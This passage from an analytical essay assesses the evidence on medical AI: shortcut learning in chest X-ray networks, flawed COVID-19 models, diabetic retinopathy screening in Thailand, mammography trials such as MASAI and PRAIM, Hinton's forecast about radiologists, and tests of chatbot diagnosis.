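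The network trained on data from both hospitals scored higher on a mixture of their patients (0.931 in the table) than on the Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) or the NIH patients alone (0.733), because it was much better at ranking patients from different hospitals than patients from the same one.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 3,000, 30 of them with pneumonia. A model that uses no information about the lungs and flags every X-ray from hospital A will catch 300 of the 330 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 91%. It will clear 2,970 of the 3,670 X-rays without pneumonia, a specificity of 81%. Its AUC is 0.86, which would look respectable in a paper. Yet it is useless to doctors at either hospital, because it flags every X-ray at A and none at B, and it has no basis for classifying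 X-rays from a third hospital.

Testing on held-out patients from A and B wouldn't reveal this model's flaw. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule like this would get an AUC of 0.861 on their own mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai patients.

A network can only use this trick if it can identify the hospital an X-ray came from. A network trained to do this was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which looks different at each hospital. But most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because hospitals process and compress their images differently.

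The same problem can arise inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers found out only later, when they looked through the images themselves, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

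### Changing how common the disease was

Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that could recognise the hospital also used this to predict pneumonia. They built five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every collection 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
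|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as where it was trained. As the hospitals' pneumonia rates diverged, its scores rose where it was trained and its estimated performance in Indiana fell. The individual Indiana figures are imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network was relying on which hospital an image came from.

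This experiment is stronger evidence than the first table, where the hospitals differed in too many ways at once. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labelling software also counted an X-ray as positive whenever the report listed pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the drop between hospitals may come from these different definitions of "pneumonia".

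The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, the highest of the three networks there, so these results don't show that pooling data from several hospitals is harmful. But its score of 0.931 was not a reliable guide to how well it would work at a new hospital. The researchers also simulated a screening programme, with the threshold set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The pooled network then cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free X-rays from its own two hospitals, but only 23% of those from Indiana.

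Other shortcuts would work at every hospital and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to spot the tube instead of the collapse. It would then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. One of the six successes pictured in the CheXNet paper is a collapsed lung with a chest tube in place. According to the caption, the network detected "the abnormal lung", but the tube is in the same part of the chest, so the network may have detected the tube instead.

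Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, tried to stop a network from using the direction of the beam in frontal X-rays as a shortcut for detecting pneumonia. Portable machines send the beam from front to back, so that view usually goes with sicker patients. In the Stanford collection used for training, however, pneumonia was almost twice as common in the back-to-front view. Their ordinary network, trained without this step, had an AUC of 0.791 at Stanford and 0.703 on another hospital's patients.

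They then trained a second network to guess the view from the first network's pneumonia score, and trained the first to detect pneumonia while making that guess impossible. The first network's AUC fell to 0.747 at Stanford but rose to 0.739 at the other hospital. Some of its original AUC at Stanford had evidently come from a pattern that didn't hold elsewhere. The method works only if someone knows about the shortcut and has recorded it in the data, and nobody at Mount Sinai had thought about reversed colours.

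### Models that held up elsewhere

Some networks did well at new hospitals. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight models on 420 X-rays from the NIH without adjusting the models first. Different teams had trained them on Stanford X-rays and entered them in a public competition. Averaged over five conditions, five of the eight did significantly better than radiologists and none did significantly worse.

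This is compatible with Zech's finding because the two studies made different comparisons. Zech and colleagues compared a network's performance at a new hospital with its performance at its home hospital, while *CheXternal* compared models with radiologists reading the same new images. On enlarged hearts, the models' average score fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH, and the radiologists' fell from 0.566 to 0.492. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did worse at the NIH than at Stanford but still matched the radiologists, probably because the NIH images were harder to read.

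The studies also covered different diseases. *CheXternal* covered fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, partly collapsed lung tissue, solid-looking lung tissue and an enlarged heart. A radiologist can largely judge these from the X-ray, whereas a diagnosis of pneumonia also depends on the patient's symptoms.

The paper suggests that newer models transfer better because public X-ray collections have become larger and better. That may be partly right, but Janizek and colleagues trained on the same Stanford collection and still saw a large drop for pneumonia, so better data can't fully explain the improvement.

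The favourable result came from 420 X-rays that appear to be the ones from the CheXNet test. They were selected to include at least 50 cases of each condition, so disease was much more common than in a hospital's ordinary workload. All eight models also lost accuracy on smartphone photographs of X-rays, which would be a convenient way to use them in clinics without digital systems. Three became significantly worse than radiologists who had the original images. Still, the result shows that X-ray networks can work outside the places where they were trained.

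### The COVID-19 models

In 2020 researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose COVID-19 from chest images, and many reported very high accuracy. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every such model published between January and early October of that year, including models that predicted how ill a patient would become. They read 319 papers in full, excluded those with poor documentation or methods, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The journal version, published in 2021, covered 62 papers and had the same conclusion, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis*.

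Papers on X-ray models had reported accuracies from 88% to 99%, and at least one CT model had a perfect AUC of 1.00. The comparison group often made the task too easy. Some researchers had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from a collection of children's X-rays. A network can score very well on such data by telling adults from children, just as the model in the worked example did by telling hospital A from hospital B.

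External validation would have caught many of these failures, but only 13 of the 61 papers reported any. In one of the 13, the supposedly external collection contained the training images. The researchers hadn't realised this, because public collections were being merged and passed on under new names. The University of Cambridge, which led the review, called these merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". Anyone could contribute images to some of them, so some patients labelled as having COVID-19 may not have had it.

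The verdict was on the published evidence and doesn't prove that all the models would have failed in a hospital. A paper could fail the initial screening because it didn't explain how the final model was chosen, so a good model with a careless write-up would have failed. But a hospital reading the papers in 2020 couldn't have identified the good models, and a reported accuracy of 99% would not have helped.

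### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy damages blood vessels in the retina and can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for review, which could take ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google's system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the lab and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

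Beede, Baylor and colleagues (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020) watched and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics. The system was designed to reject any eye photograph too poor to judge safely, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye, and the visit could mean losing a day's work.

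The system also had to upload each photograph for analysis, and some clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

Tests on stored photographs would not reveal any of these problems, even if the photographs came from other hospitals. Beede (2020) wrote in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team stopped referring every patient with a rejected photograph and had eye specialists look at the image and medical records first, so part of the remedy was a change of procedure.

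The field study came to be seen as a failure. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company founded by CheXNet co-author Andrew Ng, concluded that the technology "isn't working well in production yet". But Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients by herself and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported better results, from 7,651 patients screened with Google's system at nine Thai clinics. The study was prospective, meaning that the researchers planned it in advance and followed patients as they came in. Retina specialists in the region also read every image, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct answer. The system caught 91.4% of the patients whose sight was at risk,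 compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, and their specificity was nearly identical (95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists).

The two papers almost certainly describe much the same deployment, rather than the system before and after Google fixed it. The clinics screened these patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and Beede wrote that her team's fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's performance. The system read eye photographs as well as a specialist, and it was also frustrating to use. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports both that the system matched specialists in Thailand and that it rejected between 8% and 39% of images.

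The 2022 result is far better evidence than the CheXNet comparison because the system was tested on the patients it was meant for, the photographs came from working clinics, and the panel's answers didn't depend on the readers under test. Few other uses of AI on eye images have reached this stage. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) says that many models for optical coherence tomography, another kind of eye scan, are strong demonstrations but still lack comparable evidence from several clinics.

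The Thai study supports a claim about rates, but not yet a claim about benefit to patients. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected advantages, such as patients being more likely to act on an immediate referral, "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that a referral is of little use if the health service has no specialist to treat the patient. Every patient in the study received the system's reading, so there was no comparison group to show whether this screening saved anyone's sight.

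## Screening trials and the forecast about radiologists, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, like CheXNet. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, lightly paraphrases his remarks and includes his reason, that a network can get much more experience than a person. Hinton repeated the forecast to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet.

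Retellings of the forecast often leave out the clause about ten years. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy*, for example, replaces it with an ellipsis. The omission makes the forecast sound bolder than it was, but the ten-year deadline has now passed too.

The forecast combines claims that need different evidence. Hinton said that networks would read images better than radiologists, and his advice on training implied that radiologists would soon not be needed. He did not say that patients would get better care, but there would be little reason to follow his advice unless they did. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction about networks, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice on training, which depended on many things outside it.

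### Reading mammograms

Breast screening is a good way to test the accuracy claim because a biopsy eventually shows who had cancer, whereas in the CheXNet test nobody knew which patients had pneumonia.

In January 2020 a team led by Scott McKinney of Google published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*, describing a system "capable of surpassing human experts in breast cancer prediction". The team tested it on a representative collection of British mammograms and an American collection with extra cancers added. Its false-positive rate was lower than that of the radiologists who first read the images, by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 in the British data.

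Other scientists objected that nobody could check the work. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) pointed out that Google had not released its code and that the written description left out basic training settings. For two of the system's three networks, it omitted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. They called the paper "a promotion of a closed technology". McKinney and colleagues replied that releasing medical images widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients. That is a fair reason to withhold the images, but the critics had already said that privacy did not justify withholding the code. The missing information does not show that the result was wrong, but it meant that readers had to trust Google until someone tested the system elsewhere.

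The following year, a review commissioned by Britain's National Screening Committee was much less favourable about the field as a whole. In *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) found 12 studies, covering 131,822 women, but none of the studies had tested AI's accuracy during actual screening. Three of them compared AI systems with radiologists' original decisions about the same women. Of the 36 systems in those studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

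The figure of 34 out of 36 is weaker evidence against the systems than it sounds, because most of them seem to have been entries in a single competition. It tested 31 of them on one set of Swedish mammograms, so the figure partly reflects how many teams entered. Still, even the winner did badly. When the researchers set it to catch as many cancers as the Swedish radiologists did together, its specificity was 81.2%, compared with 98.5% for the radiologists. That is 188 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women instead of 15.

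The two systems that beat a single radiologist were Google's and an unnamed commercial product. At the same specificity, the commercial product caught 81.9% of cancers and the first radiologist caught 77.4%. Two radiologists together caught 85.0% and raised fewer false alarms. In the American data, Google's system caught 56% of cancers and the original radiologists caught 48%. Freeman and colleagues noted that these radiologists scored lower than radiologists normally do in practice. This may be partly because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 27 months, including some that were probably invisible at the time of the screen.

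These comparisons were also somewhat unfair to AI. If a system flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, she didn't get a biopsy. Even if she had cancer, the flag counted as a false alarm unless the cancer was found during follow-up, which in the Swedish studies ended after a year or two.

In smaller laboratory studies in the same review, by contrast, all five AI systems, alone or helping a reader, beat a single radiologist reading a set of test images. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes the same difference in later research. AI clearly outperforms radiologists who are reading for an experiment, but does about as well as they did when reading for real patients. The comparison with real screening decisions deserves more weight, because radiologists behave differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer and that far more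 of the images than usual contain cancer.

The best later test of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), used that comparison. It covered 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared in that time, and the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7%. The system's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. Per 1,000 women, it would flag about 1.8 more with cancer and 9 more without than the first radiologist, which is roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Fenton's estimate for the marking software of the 1990s was far higher, at 157 extra recalls per additional cancer, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a flag from one reader doesn't always lead to a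 recall.

The researchers also ran the system live at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. Its scores shifted on the new images, so it needed a new threshold for flagging a woman. Without that adjustment, a hospital using the system would not have got the accuracy reported in the paper.

When Hinton's five-year deadline arrived in 2021, the best evidence on breast screening contradicted his forecast. By 2026, a leading system could beat a single radiologist on stored mammograms from ordinary screening, which is close to what he predicted. But finding breast cancer on a mammogram is one narrow task, with huge numbers of images to learn from. Most radiology models look for a single condition in a single type of image, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a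 day's work.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the strongest evidence on what happens to patients when doctors rely on AI, which tests on stored images can't show. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *The Lancet*) reported the final results.

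In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

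Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, which follows almost directly from the sorting rule. If about a tenth of mammograms get the top score, mammograms get an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% less. So the trial was needed to test whether screening got worse when most mammograms lost their second reader, not whether the method saved work.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
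|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference just missed statistical significance.

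The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. If the program sent a woman with cancer to a single radiologist who missed it, the cancer would often appear before her next screen, so a dangerous loss of quality should raise this rate. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the usual one.

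The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper bound was just under the limit of 1.2, so the method passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. If the true ratio were 1.18, AI-supported screening would lead to about 3 more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

The *Lancet* trial did not show a statistically significant reduction in interval cancers, those diagnosed in the years after screening, but some coverage presented the result as a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release from *The Lancet*, announced a 12% reduction, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". The 12% is the difference between 82 cancers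 and 93, a gap of 11. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), written by an expert panel, correctly called the reduction nonsignificant.

The press release also highlighted 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59. A real reduction in these cancers would matter more to patients than one in the total, but if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The gap was also the largest of several such comparisons. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in all interval cancers.

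### Where did the extra cancers come from?

The trial had assigned the women to two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 of 431). More than two thirds of the rise in sensitivity therefore doesn't depend on a reduction in interval cancers.

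Most of the other extra cancers must be ones that would have stayed hidden for at least two years without AI, unless the AI group happened to have more cancer. Some would have turned up at the next screen, and finding those early may make treatment easier. Others may never have caused symptoms. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient because she has treatment she didn't need.

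The European panel thought overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, since overdiagnosis is a greater worry with in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also be small and not have spread. Later screening rounds should help to settle the matter, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found in the AI group next time.

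This program may also be limited in how far it can reduce interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, no improvement on the older version's 45.0%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of more than half of the women with interval cancers.

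### Ordinary screening in Germany

MASAI used one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. PRAIM, a German study, covered a much wider range of conditions but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists, on machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI system.

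Vara's system tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. For about 1.5% that looked highly suspicious, it kept an alert ready. The radiologist read these mammograms without help, and the alert appeared only if the radiologist had called the examination clear. The FDA prescribed the same order of reading for ImageChecker in 1998, but the new alerts were far better targeted. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, and 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, or about one in eleven. In the Plano study, ImageChecker produced about 4,500 marks for each extra cancer. (An alert covers a whole examination and a mark covers one spot, and the second German radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway.)

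After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for radiologists working without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Those using AI also recalled slightly fewer women.

The adjustment matters a lot. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it for those the AI had tagged "normal" and switched to their old software for the rest. This moved suspicious cases into the comparison group and made AI look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit while still collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with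 or without the AI viewer, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag.

That correction is sensible, and the result held up under variations of the method. A test with a sham intervention in place of AI correctly showed almost no effect. But radiologists may have had other reasons for choosing one viewer over the other, and only random assignment would deal with those. I trust the direction of the PRAIM result, which agrees with MASAI, more than the 17.6% figure.

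In situ cancers made up more than half of the adjusted gain, as their detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the data are also compatible with no rise. ImageChecker had also shifted detection towards in situ cancers, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. The paper has no figures on interval cancers, which might have shown how much of the extra detection was useful.

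Outside radiology, colonoscopy has the most trials of AI. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 of them, which concluded that doctors find more polyps with AI than without. Polyps can turn into cancer, but many never do, so finding more of them does not by itself show that patients benefit. The same is true of the extra cancers found in Sweden and Germany.

The case for better care is therefore partly proven. With AI support, a programme like Sweden's can cut nearly half of its readings and find more cancers at screening, with fair confidence that interval cancers won't rise by more than a fifth. This benefits a health service short of radiologists, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Nobody has yet shown that it saves lives. The result also doesn't apply directly to American clinics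 where one radiologist reads each mammogram, because they have no second reading to cut.

All these results come from radiologists working with AI, and the AI's errors can mislead them. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing an incorrect AI prediction. Vara's design reduces this risk for suspicious cases by having the radiologist give an answer before seeing the AI's, but its "normal" tags appear before the reading starts.

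### The demand for radiologists

The forecast failed most clearly on jobs. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, but this is a poor guide to the profession as a whole, which grew much less.

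Estimates of radiologists' average income in 2025 range from $520,000, which Gans quotes, to $571,000, which appears in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. The lower figure is 48% above the 2015 average, though general inflation accounts for most of that rise.

One explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Gans cites an estimate that radiologists spend about a third of their time on diagnosis and much of the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. This can explain why the profession still exists, but not why it grew. If AI took over a third of the work and the total stayed the same, hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists.

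Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more Americans had health insurance. AI may have added to the demand by making scans faster and cheaper.

Payment rules and liability concerns also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is unclear who would be liable if an AI system missed a cancer, and insurers worry that a faulty system would repeat the same error across many patients. These obstacles would keep radiologists employed even if AI read every image better than they did, so the job figures are weak evidence about AI's accuracy.

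They also make radiology a less useful guide to other occupations, because many jobs have no payment rule that requires a licensed human, and in some of them demand won't grow when the work gets cheaper. Gans, by contrast, argues that the survival of a job so clearly at risk should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere.

Hinton's advice would have done damage if medical schools and hospitals had followed it. An American radiologist trains for six or seven years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees after 2016, the last ones would have qualified in about 2023, during a shortage. The trainee radiologist who wrote the New Republic article knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

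In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie, he said he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim that he meant only image analysis is hard to reconcile with his advice to stop training radiologists, whose job involves much more than images. He gave a better explanation in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans, a job that a forecast about image analysis would have covered.

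The claim about direction is easier to defend, at least for breast screening, but it can't be tested without a date. In 2023 Hinton said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said he was off by about a factor of three, which would move his original five-year deadline to 2031. He now expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists carry on with their other work.

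MASAI could not test that prediction, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues came closer by using the German data to simulate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The AI group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than that of two radiologists without AI. Recalls would have fallen by 15%. The simulation can't show how radiologists would perform if they read only the difficult cases.

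## Chatbots as diagnosticians, 2023 to 2026

Hospitals bought the programs that read mammograms and X-rays, and each program did one narrow job. Anyone with an internet connection could ask ChatGPT about any symptom, so patients were using it for diagnosis before researchers had worked out how to test it. Less than a year after its release in November 2022, ChatGPT had a success story comparable to the Tokyo leukaemia case.

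### The boy who saw 17 doctors

Alex was four when he began having pain so bad that his nanny gave him a painkiller every day. Over the next three years he also stopped growing for a while, had severe headaches and began to drag his left foot. According to TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain*, his family took him to 17 doctors, and none could explain all his symptoms.

In 2023 Alex's mother, Courtney, copied the notes from his MRI scans into ChatGPT line by line. She added that he wouldn't sit cross-legged, which she took as a sign that something structural was wrong. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and makes it stretch abnormally. Courtney took the idea to a new neurosurgeon, who pointed out on the MRI images where the cord was stuck. Alex had surgery and was still recovering when the story appeared.

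The claim that ChatGPT suggested the correct diagnosis holds up well, since a specialist confirmed that diagnosis from the images. But ChatGPT had a lot of help. Doctors had ordered the scans and written the notes, and Courtney had picked out a telling symptom. The comparison with 17 doctors is also unfair to the earlier ones, who saw Alex before most of his symptoms had appeared. The article doesn't include the number of other conditions ChatGPT suggested.

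To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to recruit people with unexplained symptoms before they consulted a chatbot, keep every conversation, and follow each person until doctors reached a diagnosis. They would then need to count the correct suggestions that doctors had missed, the wrong suggestions that led to needless tests, and the false reassurances that kept people away from a doctor. The failures seldom make the news, because when a parent takes a chatbot's wrong suggestion to a neurosurgeon, the only result is a wasted appointment.

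Enough people use chatbots for health advice to produce many such stories, even if success is very rare. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) cites surveys in which one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. If one in 100,000 of them had an experience like Courtney's in a given year, there would be over 400 stories.

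OpenAI now publishes stories of this kind itself. *How ChatGPT helped Ben and Ashley Thompson advocate for their son Jack* credits the chatbot with helping two parents recognise that their son needed an urgent scan. Doctors found a tumour on his optic nerves. The story may well be accurate, but OpenAI selected it for publication.

### Microsoft's test on published cases

In the 2025 Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test of diagnosis. The doctor or AI system first gets two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers, and another compares the diagnosis with the published one. Each test ordered adds to the total cost of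 the diagnosis.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. The researchers compared the system with 21 British and American doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
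| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' figure covers only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so this didn't give them an advantage. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Nearly all the accuracy came from o3, a model OpenAI sold to the public, and the panel mainly saved money.

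The journal picks difficult, instructive cases. No patient in this set was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so a system was not penalized for always suspecting serious disease. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and don't know whether the advantage extends to everyday illness.

The doctors also worked under unusual limits. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The ban was reasonable because the published answers are online, but doctors with a hard case do look things up and ask colleagues. They averaged 36 cases each at about 12 minutes a case, or about seven hours in total, with no patient's health at stake.

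So the abstract's "four times higher" than doctors poorly describes what a hospital would gain. Still, even the best doctor got only 41%, and it is hard to believe that a search engine would have closed the whole gap to 80%. The test is good evidence of an impressive success rate on difficult cases.

A Harvard study published in *Science* in April 2026 avoided the problem of selected cases. Its researchers compared second opinions from AI and from doctors on patients picked at random from an emergency room, according to the abstract in Medical Brief. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 patients, M3 Global Research reports. When patients first arrived, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of them, and the doctors for 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates. That is 51 patients against 38 to 42, a gap small enough that luck could explain a good part of it. But these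 were ordinary emergency patients, so the model's strength can't be limited to journal puzzles. The researchers tested only reasoning from text, and called for trials on live patients.

### Doctors with a chatbot beside them

Hospitals that buy a chatbot usually give it to their doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran an early randomised trial of this arrangement that is still the most cited. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Raters who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

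Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the adjusted difference as 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, much higher than the doctors who had access to it.

The 92% is uncertain, partly because it comes from a secondary analysis of a handful of cases. The estimated advantage over doctors without GPT-4 was 16 points, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 30. GPT-4 did only the last part of the work alone, since someone had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because a language model can list every finding for and against a diagnosis in seconds. The doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and may not have written down everything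 they thought.

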